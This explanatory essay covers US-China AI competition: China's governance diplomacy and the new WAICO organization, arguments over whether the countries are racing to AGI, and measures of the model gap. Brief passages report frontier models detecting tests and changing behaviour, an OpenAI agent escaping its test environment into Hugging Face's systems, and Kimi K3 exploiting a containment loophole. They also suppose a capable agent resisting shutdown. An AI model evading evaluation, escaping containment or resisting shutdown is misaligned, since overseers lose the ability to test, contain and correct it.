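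The most important goals have no agreed measure. The State Council never said what would count as a "major breakthrough" in theory, which technologies had to be world-leading by 2025, or how to recognize the world's primary innovation center. "AI Plus" sets percentages, but these are also unclear. An adoption rate of 70 percent could refer to people, companies or devices, and might include someone who asks a phone assistant for the weather. The minister gave a more useful figure, that over 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025. But a factory with one camera that checks for defects could still count the same as a factory that AI largely runs.

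China still lags in chips, one of the weaknesses it admitted in 2017. Its new five-year plan still calls for "decisive breakthroughs in key core technologies" and for upgrading high-end processors, which would be unnecessary if China had closed the gap.

### The case China makes abroad

Xi set out China's diplomatic position most fully in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, published as Xi (2026), *Full text*. He called AI "an invaluable asset that encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom" and argued that everyone should benefit from it because people everywhere contributed to it. He said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and called on countries to share their work, encourage open source and agree early on common rules, with an important role for the United Nations.

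Poorer countries are central to the argument. Xi warned of "new historical injustice" if the Global South (the mostly poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) misses the AI revolution as many of its countries missed earlier industrial ones. On this view, access to AI is part of a country's right to develop, and no supplier should be able to withhold it. Premier Li Qiang had warned more sharply a year earlier of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

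Xi also objected to "overstretching the national security concept" and to placing one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but the complaint fits American export controls. From Beijing's point of view, Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would divide the world into AI haves and have-nots.

Xi also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI "is always under human control", and spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Arcesati cautions that "controllable" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and that it's not clear that Chinese leaders worry about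 AI pursuing its own goals in the way many Western safety researchers do.

China's concern with safety predates the speech, but translation has partly hidden it. In the discussion under the forum post fortyeridania (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Wei Dai pointed out that Chinese uses one word for both "safety" and "security", and that the English version of the 2017 plan always says "security" in the section on supervising AI. "AI security supervision" sounds like police work rather than the product testing that "AI safety supervision" would suggest. The plan also lists "robot alienation" among problems countries should study together. Wei Dai guessed this might mean robots developing alien values, though another reader thought it referred to workers who lose their jobs to robots.

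### From the 2023 initiative to a new organization

China has turned these arguments into a series of proposals. In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, highlights two of the initiative's general principles: respect for each country's sovereignty over how it uses AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under the United Nations. The initiative also opposed exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI. China later sponsored a resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus.

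On July 26, 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, China released its own. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) opens by calling AI "an international public good that benefits mankind", while the White House plan opens with technological dominance. The same day, Li Qiang promised "more Chinese solutions" for governing AI and proposed a new international body, according to *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (Wang and Gong, 2025).

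That body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos, Brazil and South Africa. More countries joined within weeks, and by November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). SESEC's list of the first 37 does not include the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any member of the European Union.

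WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai and lies outside the UN system, although its members promise to support the UN's work. A council makes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out. Any country can join. The organization will train people, share technology, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and promote what its members consider fair global governance. According to a Chinese estimate that SESEC cites, the 37 countries cover nearly half the world's land and people, but China accounts for a large share of those people.

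WAICO is still in the early stages of being set up. China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first member to do so. SESEC reported in the summer that the organization had not yet settled its leadership.

Xi's offers of help are more concrete but small. China will provide 5,000 places over five years in training programs and seminars for people from developing countries. If all of them went to the other 37 members of WAICO, each would get about 27 a year. China will also develop AI centers with regional groups such as the African Union and give 30 countries access to its AI weather-warning system, which could save lives at fairly low cost.

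António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres also said that a handful of countries or companies could not be allowed to govern AI. Xinhua, as China's state news agency, had an interest in reporting that remark, but many governments without AI companies of their own would agree with it.

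### Does the cooperation serve the leadership?

Many foreign analysts think so. Schaefer describes WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to get the Global South to adopt Chinese AI. Chinese open models are popular partly because American companies offer few cheap, open alternatives, and Schaefer sees this as a rare chance for China to make other countries depend on its technology. Johnson likewise interprets the overseas expansion of companies such as Alibaba as a sign that Beijing sees advanced AI as "a lever of international power".

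The 2017 plan contains good evidence for this interpretation. Nine years before WAICO existed, the State Council included in its plan to lead a proposal to "promote the establishment of international AI organizations" and to draw up international standards jointly. The proposal comes in a passage about helping Chinese AI companies buy foreign firms, open research centers abroad and spread their technology through the Belt and Road, China's program of overseas investment. Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council urged companies to lead the writing of international standards so that Chinese products would sell better overseas.

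The cooperation can still be genuine. The White House also expects to gain influence by supplying other countries with AI, and those countries may welcome it anyway. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, notes that officials in Washington will probably dismiss Xi's language but are not its intended audience. Offers to include poorer countries carry more weight with leaders whose countries have no advanced AI companies, and nearly all countries have none. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at a leading Beijing university, presents WAICO as a way to give those countries a stronger voice.

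The case that China is sincere is perhaps strongest on safety, because a ruling party that works so hard to control information has its own reasons to fear AI that nobody can control. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, notes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches and now give it a prominent place. Lu links the change to the progress of Chinese models. When they lagged, dangerous AI seemed a distant problem, but now that they are approaching the frontier, a country that wants to be a credible leader has to address it. The timing doesn't settle whether China is sincere, because a country near the frontier has both more to fear from AI and more to gain from looking responsible. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

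Leading and cooperating are compatible as general aims. A country can have the best laboratories and still train foreign engineers, publish its models and agree to safety rules. The aims conflict in particular policies. WAICO's members say they want a "non-discriminatory" environment for AI, while China's finance ministry proposes to favor domestic products over foreign ones. Xi promises respect for the diversity of cultures, but Costigan doubts that Beijing would welcome Taiwan's effort to reduce its dependence on Chinese models by building a language model on its own data and traditional characters. The Chinese government also objects to other countries' broad ideas of national security, but it has spent years encouraging its own civilian researchers to work on defense.

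Open models will probably be the clearest test of whether China means what it says about a shared good. Sharing them suits China now, while its companies want foreign users and have fewer chips than their American rivals. It will become more expensive as training costs rise and companies need the revenue, and riskier as the models grow more capable. Arcesati mentions media reports that China may restrict foreign access to some of its open models, perhaps for safety or to stop know-how from leaking abroad. It would be strong evidence of China's sincerity if it kept publishing its best models after taking the lead. If it stopped, the reason might still be safety, and outsiders would need to see whether Chinese companies could still use the same models freely at home.

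WAICO will be another test once it is running. SESEC asks whether it will produce real pluralism or simply lead its members to adopt Chinese standards, given that most of them have limited technology of their own. It would count in China's favor if the council adopted a standard that Chinese companies disliked, or if the matching service sent a member to an Indian or European supplier. Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology organizations have not been especially successful, and wants to see a broader range of countries join first.

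## The case against treating AI as a race

Critics of the AI race make two arguments that people often conflate. The factual argument is that the two countries are not in the same race, because American companies are trying to build AGI while China's government mainly wants AI in use across its economy. The policy argument is that racing would leave the United States worse off even if China is a serious rival. Either argument could be right without the other. If China did turn out to be racing to build AGI, the factual argument would fail, but the dangers described in the policy argument would be greater.

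### Whether the two countries want the same thing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke published *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* in The Wire China in September 2025. They accepted that a race to AGI was under way, but thought only American companies were in it. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close, and thought current methods were promising but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders had never made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they even wanted it.

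The best evidence in The Wire China is how Beijing responded when Chinese models became good. In 2024, Zhipu and DeepSeek released models that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke considered a match for Western ones. China's government then put more effort into getting companies to use AI, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke connect to its wish to move the economy away from low-cost exports. A government set on AGI might instead have given its strongest laboratory a great deal of money and as many chips as it could find, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Manhattan Project.

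According to the Brookings article on China's "multiple AI races", Chinese developers compete instead on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. They make models more efficient with methods such as quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers in a coarser format. Alibaba can halve the memory its models need this way without making them noticeably worse. ByteDance and others already sell phones with an assistant that can operate apps by itself, and several companies are preparing to make humanoid robots by the thousands.

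These aims are closer to American ones than they first appear. A company that can train a good model on fewer chips has an advantage in any race, including one to AGI. Brookings acknowledges that Chinese companies are also rushing to build world-class models.

Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, doubts that "China" has a single goal. Graylin writes in the Asia Society paper that Chinese laboratories compete with one another to survive, and that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before it became famous. Companies even began publishing their models for different commercial reasons. Alibaba wanted cloud customers, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted outside developers to build on its work. But if companies choose their own goals, some can pursue AGI while the government concentrates on factories. Graylin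 also concedes that the state can redirect companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also concludes, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The companies' lobbying gives that conclusion some support. But the story could be true whoever promotes it, and showing that it is false requires evidence about China. Ó hÉigeartaigh still considers it plausible, in another passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that AI will at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

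Rendall and colleagues agree that China is not obviously racing. They point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales. But their account of China relies partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh and Paul Triolo, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

### Chinese developers and officials who aim high

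Brookings claims that Chinese developers talk less about AGI, but names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions. They are important exceptions because their companies make two of China's most influential families of models. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report in which Wu called AGI Alibaba's primary objective.

Other companies have since become more open about their ambitions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improving AI a very plain idea. The writer's impression is that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. A company with those beliefs might hurry toward AGI without expecting the winner to dominate the world.

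The Chinese government's position on AGI is also in dispute. Eric Schmidt, who chaired the US commission that called for winning the technology competition, has more recently criticized American companies for fixating on AGI and praised China for spreading AI through its society. Researchers at CSET replied that China does both and has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". They say it supports several routes to AGI, including the large models familiar in the West, AI modeled on the brain, systems that connect AI to human brains, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world.

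Embodied AI makes the evidence about China's goals harder to interpret. Brookings counts a robot in a Chinese factory as an example of adoption, but several leading Chinese scientists see such machines as the most likely route to an early form of AGI, because they supply endless data and let the AI learn for itself. If those scientists are right, China may be doing AGI research in places where foreigners see only industrial policy. CSET's reply shows that China supports AGI research, but not whether AGI is a high priority, because CSET does not say how much the state spends on any of these routes.

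China's official language is competitive. The 2017 plan used the phrase "commanding heights", and the latest five-year plan promises strong support for chips and models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes similar statements from later years. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in critical AI technologies, and in 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen described AI in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, as the commanding height in the competition among major powers. These statements show that China wants to lead, but they don't mention AGI. A country can want to lead in chips, robots and software without believing that one invention will decide the whole competition.

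But the absence of the term "AGI" from Chinese plans proves little either, because someone who searches them for American vocabulary could miss work on self-improving AI. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China is further along with such AI than many Westerners realize, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms.

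Chinese views may also have changed since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to jacquesthibs. So at least some people with access to the Party's most authoritative journal no longer treat such AI as a distant fantasy. The article may represent only the journal's view, and it did not call for slowing down.

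The most quoted Chinese remark about speed came from Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, in September 2026. American developers had been warning that their models were becoming hard to control. Xu suggested that Chinese developers could not yet perceive such risks and "may need to speed up their pace" until they could, but added that China had to balance development against risk (Reuters, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks*, 2026). *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Qian accepts part of this premise, on the grounds that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier.

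Xu's remark is evidence that an important Chinese executive wants to go faster, but Huawei has a commercial interest in speed. It is China's main domestic supplier of equipment for training AI, so faster development means more orders. According to Zhou (2026), in *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia*, Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that the company assumes AI may be the last technological revolution in human society and wants an advantage in it. Guo also said Huawei's goal in computing is to become Nvidia.

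Xu may also be wrong about the risks, because Chinese developers may face the dangers Americans describe even without speeding up. Thorbecke mentions a test in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in the closed environment meant to contain it.

By late 2026, some of China's leading companies are pursuing AGI and the state supports some of the research, so it is too strong to say that China isn't pursuing it. The remaining factual argument is that nobody has found a national crash program, and that the government's largest and most visible efforts are about using AI.

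### A choice or a shortage of chips

China might spend less on AGI because its government has other priorities, or because its companies cannot get the chips. Brookings thinks both are true. Observers can't separate the two explanations by looking at spending alone. They would learn more by watching whether spending on AGI rises when Chinese companies can get more chips.

The United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, but Beijing limited imports to protect China's own chip industry, according to Brookings, and required companies to get approval before buying any. Graylin writes that remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggest that no H200s had been sold to China by about April 2026.

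A government that expected a lead of a few months to decide the future would be unlikely to turn down computing power its laboratories could use, so the episode counts against the idea that Beijing was racing to reach a threshold it thought was near. Beijing may still have been ambitious, because a country preparing for a long race might accept slower progress now to stop depending on a rival that can cut off its supply. The government's approval process also implies that some Chinese companies wanted the chips.

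The Chinese government's handling of the chips the country already has also suggests that it is not racing to AGI. Many of them sit in small, scattered data centers, and under the new five-year plan the government wants to make them available to ordinary businesses. A state in a hurry to reach AGI would more likely gather them for one or two laboratories. The different-goals argument would be much weaker if Beijing started to do that, told the laboratories to keep their best models secret and moved subsidies from users of AI to the training of ever larger models.

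The best measure of a company's priorities would be the share of its computing power that it uses to train frontier models. A Chinese company has less computing power than an American one, so it will probably use less for training in total, whatever its priorities. If its share is similar, it has similar priorities and fewer chips, but if its new chips go mainly to serving customers, it has probably chosen a different business. Companies in both countries keep most of these figures private.

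On the evidence so far, the chip shortage seems to explain the companies' behavior better than the government's. Xu said on the day of his remark about speed that Huawei could not make enough AI equipment to meet domestic demand, so many Chinese developers are presumably doing less than they would like. The government, however, has mostly passed up chances to concentrate its resources on AGI. This matters for American policy because, if export controls are what is holding Chinese companies back, the two countries' goals may look much more alike once China can make enough of its own chips.

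### Three dangers in racing to superintelligence

The policy argument doesn't depend on settling these questions. An October 2026 paper by Rendall and colleagues sets out three dangers for a country that races to superintelligence.

At most one country can win an AI race, and it may not be the United States. An American push to win could also create the competitor that the United States fears, by persuading China to make superintelligence a national goal, which it has not clearly done.

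A race could also lead to war. It would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country falling behind might be tempted to let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Or it might attack before its rival became unbeatable. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a country would start a preventive war over AI, since China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But leaders who believed the race narrative would find superintelligence harder to dismiss, and the danger would be greatest if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

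The third danger is that people lose control of AI. Developers train a model by rewarding what it does, but they cannot easily see why it does it, and a model that behaves well in training may behave differently in use. Frontier models can often detect when they are being tested, and some then change their behavior. In July 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke out of its test environment and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That agent was far from superintelligent, and a more capable one might resist attempts to stop it, because staying on would help it achieve almost any goal.

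Racing increases the danger because developers can build powerful AI faster if they don't make it safe. A race leaves less time for safety research and draws people away from it. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to help each other. Careful developers may disagree about whether a system is safe, and the least cautious of them decides when it is first used. Rendall and colleagues think the possibility of disaster is serious enough to change what a sensible country would do, though they don't claim that disaster is certain.

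An example with invented numbers shows how much the case for racing depends on the added risk of losing control of AI. Suppose racing raises America's chance of finishing ahead of China from 50 to 70 percent, provided that someone keeps control of the AI, but also raises the chance that nobody does from 5 to 15 percent. Score an American victory as 1, a Chinese victory as 0 and a loss of control as −*L*. Without racing, the expected score is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05*L*, or 0.475 − 0.05*L*. With racing, it is 0.85 × 0.7 − 0.15*L*, or 0.595 − 0.15*L*. Racing is better only if *L* is below 1.2, so losing control would have to be less than 1.2 points worse than a Chinese victory, which is itself one point worse than an American one. But if racing raised the chance of losing control by just one percentage point, to 6 percent, it would be better as long as *L* was below about 18. People who favor racing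 may therefore believe that extinction would be much worse than a Chinese victory but that haste adds little to the risk.

Supporters of the race can also argue that a lead makes AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States use some months of it for safety work when that mattered most, then offer China a settlement from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this requires a lot to go right. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States reached superintelligence, and then accept American terms. The US government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in that. They add that an American monopoly might help a would-be dictator at home.

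The last objection seems the most important, because a lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to slow down. In a race, the leader always has a reason to wait for a bigger lead before slowing down. Aschenbrenner's plan would be more convincing if the United States decided in advance how large a lead it needed and what it would do once it had that lead.

### What haste does to safety rules and to the lead

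Many politicians and companies argue that a country should drop safety rules to win the race and deal with any problems afterwards. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri accepts national security as the goal. To serve it, the sacrifice would have to produce a lasting lead, speed up innovation and make the country safer on balance, and Abiri thinks it does none of these.

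To show how briefly a lead can last, Abiri cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Such figures may be unreliable, but a country makes a bad trade if it permanently gives up safeguards for a lead of about a year.

Abiri's argument about innovation is weaker. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and Abiri credits environmental standards with helping create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. But those standards created customers for cleaner cars, while a test for dangerous capabilities may only delay a model. The comparison works better for AI agents, because businesses will hesitate to give an agent access to their accounts until someone has shown it is reliable.

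On security, Abiri argues that deregulation exposes a country first to cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. Later, models could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually companies could deploy AGI that nobody can control. A foreign government or a terrorist can exploit an unsafe American model as easily as a Chinese one. This is a good argument against removing all safeguards, but it leaves open how strict they should be. The Trump administration itself moved some way back toward oversight in June 2026 while still aiming for dominance.

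Abiri sees a similar process in Beijing. In 2023 China's regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI, apparently to help Chinese companies, but kept security assessments and political controls on content. This seems to conflict with Graylin's remark that China's AI industry is among the most heavily regulated in the world. Both may be right, because a government can strictly control chatbots' answers about the Party while giving companies more freedom to develop new models quickly. Some critics of the race still disagree about China, because loosening rules to compete would mean that it is racing to some extent.

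Matthew Tokson and Yonathan Arbel argue in Lawfare that racing may not preserve the lead, because a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. A competitor can also train its model on a better model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese developers did this to its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

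Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads last. A few countries have led in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades because these depend on factories, huge investments and skills that are hard to write down. This supports controls on chipmaking equipment, which protect that kind of lead. It gives less support to rushing out new models, since competitors can learn from a released model what is possible.

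The two professors, Arbel and Tokson, worry most about safety. Pete Hegseth has argued that the US military has more to fear from moving too slowly than from "imperfect alignment" (alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want). The professors expect this kind of thinking to make commanders hand decisions to machines because people are too slow. Both sides in the war in Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, but they would prefer the government to treat AI like medicines or power plants, weighing the benefits of leading against the harm each product could do.

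Critics also think talk of a race could create a security dilemma where there was none, because each government would take the other's investments as evidence of racing.

### A view from Tsinghua

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race hides how much the two countries still depend on each other's researchers, suppliers and open-source software. Xiao also argues that such talk rewards speed, so developers share less about risks, and that it encourages officials to see even a precaution as a hostile move.

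Xiao's most original point is that an AI accident can look like an attack from outside. AI systems fail because of bad data, technical faults or unexpected interactions. If one country's AI agent damaged another's power grid by mistake, officials who believed they were in a race would be quick to suspect the first country's government. They might also have very little time to find out what had happened, because AI systems act so fast. The race could therefore harm a country even if neither side chose to attack.

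Xiao does not ask the two countries to stop competing, but thinks a grand agreement is unrealistic while trust is so low. Xiao proposes smaller steps, such as exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises for AI accidents, agreed terms and a way to communicate about incidents whose cause is unclear. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but it is unclear whether officials would use it in a crisis. Thorbecke recalls that when a Chinese balloon flew over the United States in 2023, the Pentagon called its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line and they declined to answer.

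Xiao's argument suits Beijing, which also objects to export controls and to talk of a zero-sum contest. That is a reason to check it, but American critics with no connection to Beijing make most of the same points. Xiao also says that talk of a race affects policymakers in both countries, which is more even-handed than many official Chinese statements.

### The reply that China will not stop

Supporters of the race respond to these warnings by arguing that China will not slow down even if the United States does. In Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says, "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race."

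Beijing gave this answer considerable support in September 2026. After American executives called for slower development, China's foreign ministry indicated that it saw no reason to pause, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that China also rejected what it saw as "fearmongering". Thorbecke says Beijing sees the calls as an attempt to hold China back. Xu's remark came the same week.

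The critics should grant that American restraint does not bind China, but they can still dispute how much of its lead the United States would lose. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and they would catch up less quickly than their current pace suggests. They would not stop, because Brookings thinks distillation explains only part of their success and that they have also made genuine advances of their own. An American pause would therefore still give up at least some of the country's lead.

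The reply is a weaker answer to the danger of losing control, because an American system that nobody can control is no safer if China is building one too. But if China carries on, an American pause only postpones the danger, unless researchers use the time to make AI safer or diplomats use it to reach an agreement.

Many of the measures the critics want would not require the United States to fall behind. Rendall and colleagues recommend that it do more safety research and share the results, since no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, without giving up any weapons itself. Some AI safety methods also make models more useful, which limits what can be shared, but a method for detecting deceptive behavior would probably help both countries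 more than it would help either against the other.

China also has its own reasons to be careful. In *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), The Straits Times reports that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers warned about. Reuters says China is drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September 2026, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and raises the question of whether it could escape human control. Thorbecke concludes that China is no longer a convincing excuse for American lawmakers to do nothing. That seems right about rules for products. But none of these Chinese measures clearly limits how powerful a model a company may build, and supporters of the race say China would never accept that kind of limit.

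Beijing can make the same reply. Xu wants Chinese developers to speed up because the Americans are ahead, and Americans want to speed up because the Chinese are close behind. If both governments accept this reasoning, neither can slow down, even if both would prefer to. The reasoning is a good argument against promising to stop regardless of what China does, but few of the critics ask for that. They could answer it by proposing that each side's restraint depend on the other's, as long as each government has some way of finding out what the other is building.

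## Which country is ahead, and by what measure

The United States has the best AI models and most of the world's AI computing power. China has many more factory robots and much more electricity, and people download its open-weight models at least as often as American ones. Researchers measure the gap between the two countries' models in different ways, and so reach different answers about whose are better.

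### How many months behind

Researchers often express the gap in months, counting from when an American model first reached a certain score to when a Chinese model reached it.

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models, gave it nine tests in cybersecurity, programming, science and mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released on December 11, 2025. The lag is therefore 187 days, or just over six months.

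CAISI combines the results of many tests into one score using item response theory, a statistical method also used for school exams. The method estimates how hard each task is and how able each model is, based on which tasks the models solve. As with chess ratings, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one solves it about 91 percent of the time.

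The overall score hides large differences between skills. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 was about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was then only four months old. On three sets of high-school mathematics problems, it scored above 95 percent, level with the best American models, but a test can't distinguish between models that all score near the maximum. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, against 78 percent for GPT-5.5 and 80 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

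Zhipu placed its model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on its own private programming test. Developers can train on public tests, by accident or on purpose, so the private test is probably the better guide. CAISI is not a neutral judge, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. But it reproduced two of Zhipu's published results to check that it had set up the model properly.

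Other estimates are similar. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier when it tested the model in April 2026. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that time was American.

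Part of the variation comes from how the lag is calculated. Companies release models every few months, so a Chinese model seldom exactly matches the score of an American one. Suppose a Chinese model comes out in August and scores higher than an American model from January but lower than one from May. The lag is three months if measured from May and seven if measured from January. American developers presumably passed the Chinese model's level between those months, so the first figure is too low and the second too high. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

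Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. The 2026 edition of the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put it at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record low of around 3 percent. These figures can't all measure the same thing. The gap in any one skill can also differ widely from the average. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test of cyberattack ability, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

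The newest Chinese models don't settle which country is ahead. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October, matched an American model after 93 days on one index but trailed the leaders by 11 to 12 points on another. On the first index, Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. So a large American company can be as far behind as a Chinese startup, and only a few companies hold the national lead.

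A lag in months is also a poor measure on its own when progress is speeding up, because a steady lag can hide a growing gap in ability. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, and that in 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points and four months. At 14 points a year, the closed models would need about seven months to gain eight points. If they did it in four, they were improving at about 24 points a year, though a few large jumps could distort averages over such a short period.

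### Unreleased models and borrowed ability

Release dates show when the public got a model, not when its developer had it. If American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese ones do, the true lag is longer than the measured one:

true lag = measured lag + American delay − Chinese delay

If the measured lag is six months, and American companies delay their releases by four months and Chinese companies by one, China would be nine months behind. Nobody outside the companies knows the real delays. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) mentions reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed, though that may only mean that customers can't download it.

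Distillation also distorts the comparison, because a Chinese developer that trains on American models' answers can score nearly as well without being nearly as good at research. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish the capabilities China develops with its own chips, people and data from those it derives from the United States. Derived capabilities include those gained through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the help that Chinese engineers get from American models in their daily work.

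The measured gap is the right one for judging what China can do today, because a hospital or an army that uses a Chinese model gets the same answers whether or not the model's ability was distilled from American ones. The homegrown part of that ability matters more for predicting what would happen if American companies slowed down or cut off access. But nobody has a reliable way to measure that part, because a distilled model contains no record of how much of its ability came from another model.

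### Chips, money, factories and people

The gap between the two countries is much wider on several other measures than on model scores, and China leads on some of them.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute | about 70% | about 10% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Share of open-model downloads, year to August 2025 | about 16% | about 17% |
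| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | about 34,000 | about 295,000 |
| Share of top AI researchers working there, 2022 | 42% | 28% |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | about 4,400 TWh | about 10,000 TWh |

The compute estimate comes from Foreign Affairs, and the figures for models and investment come from the Stanford AI Index. The private investment figures overstate the American lead somewhat because they exclude Chinese state funding, but that funding would have to be enormous to close a 23-to-one gap.

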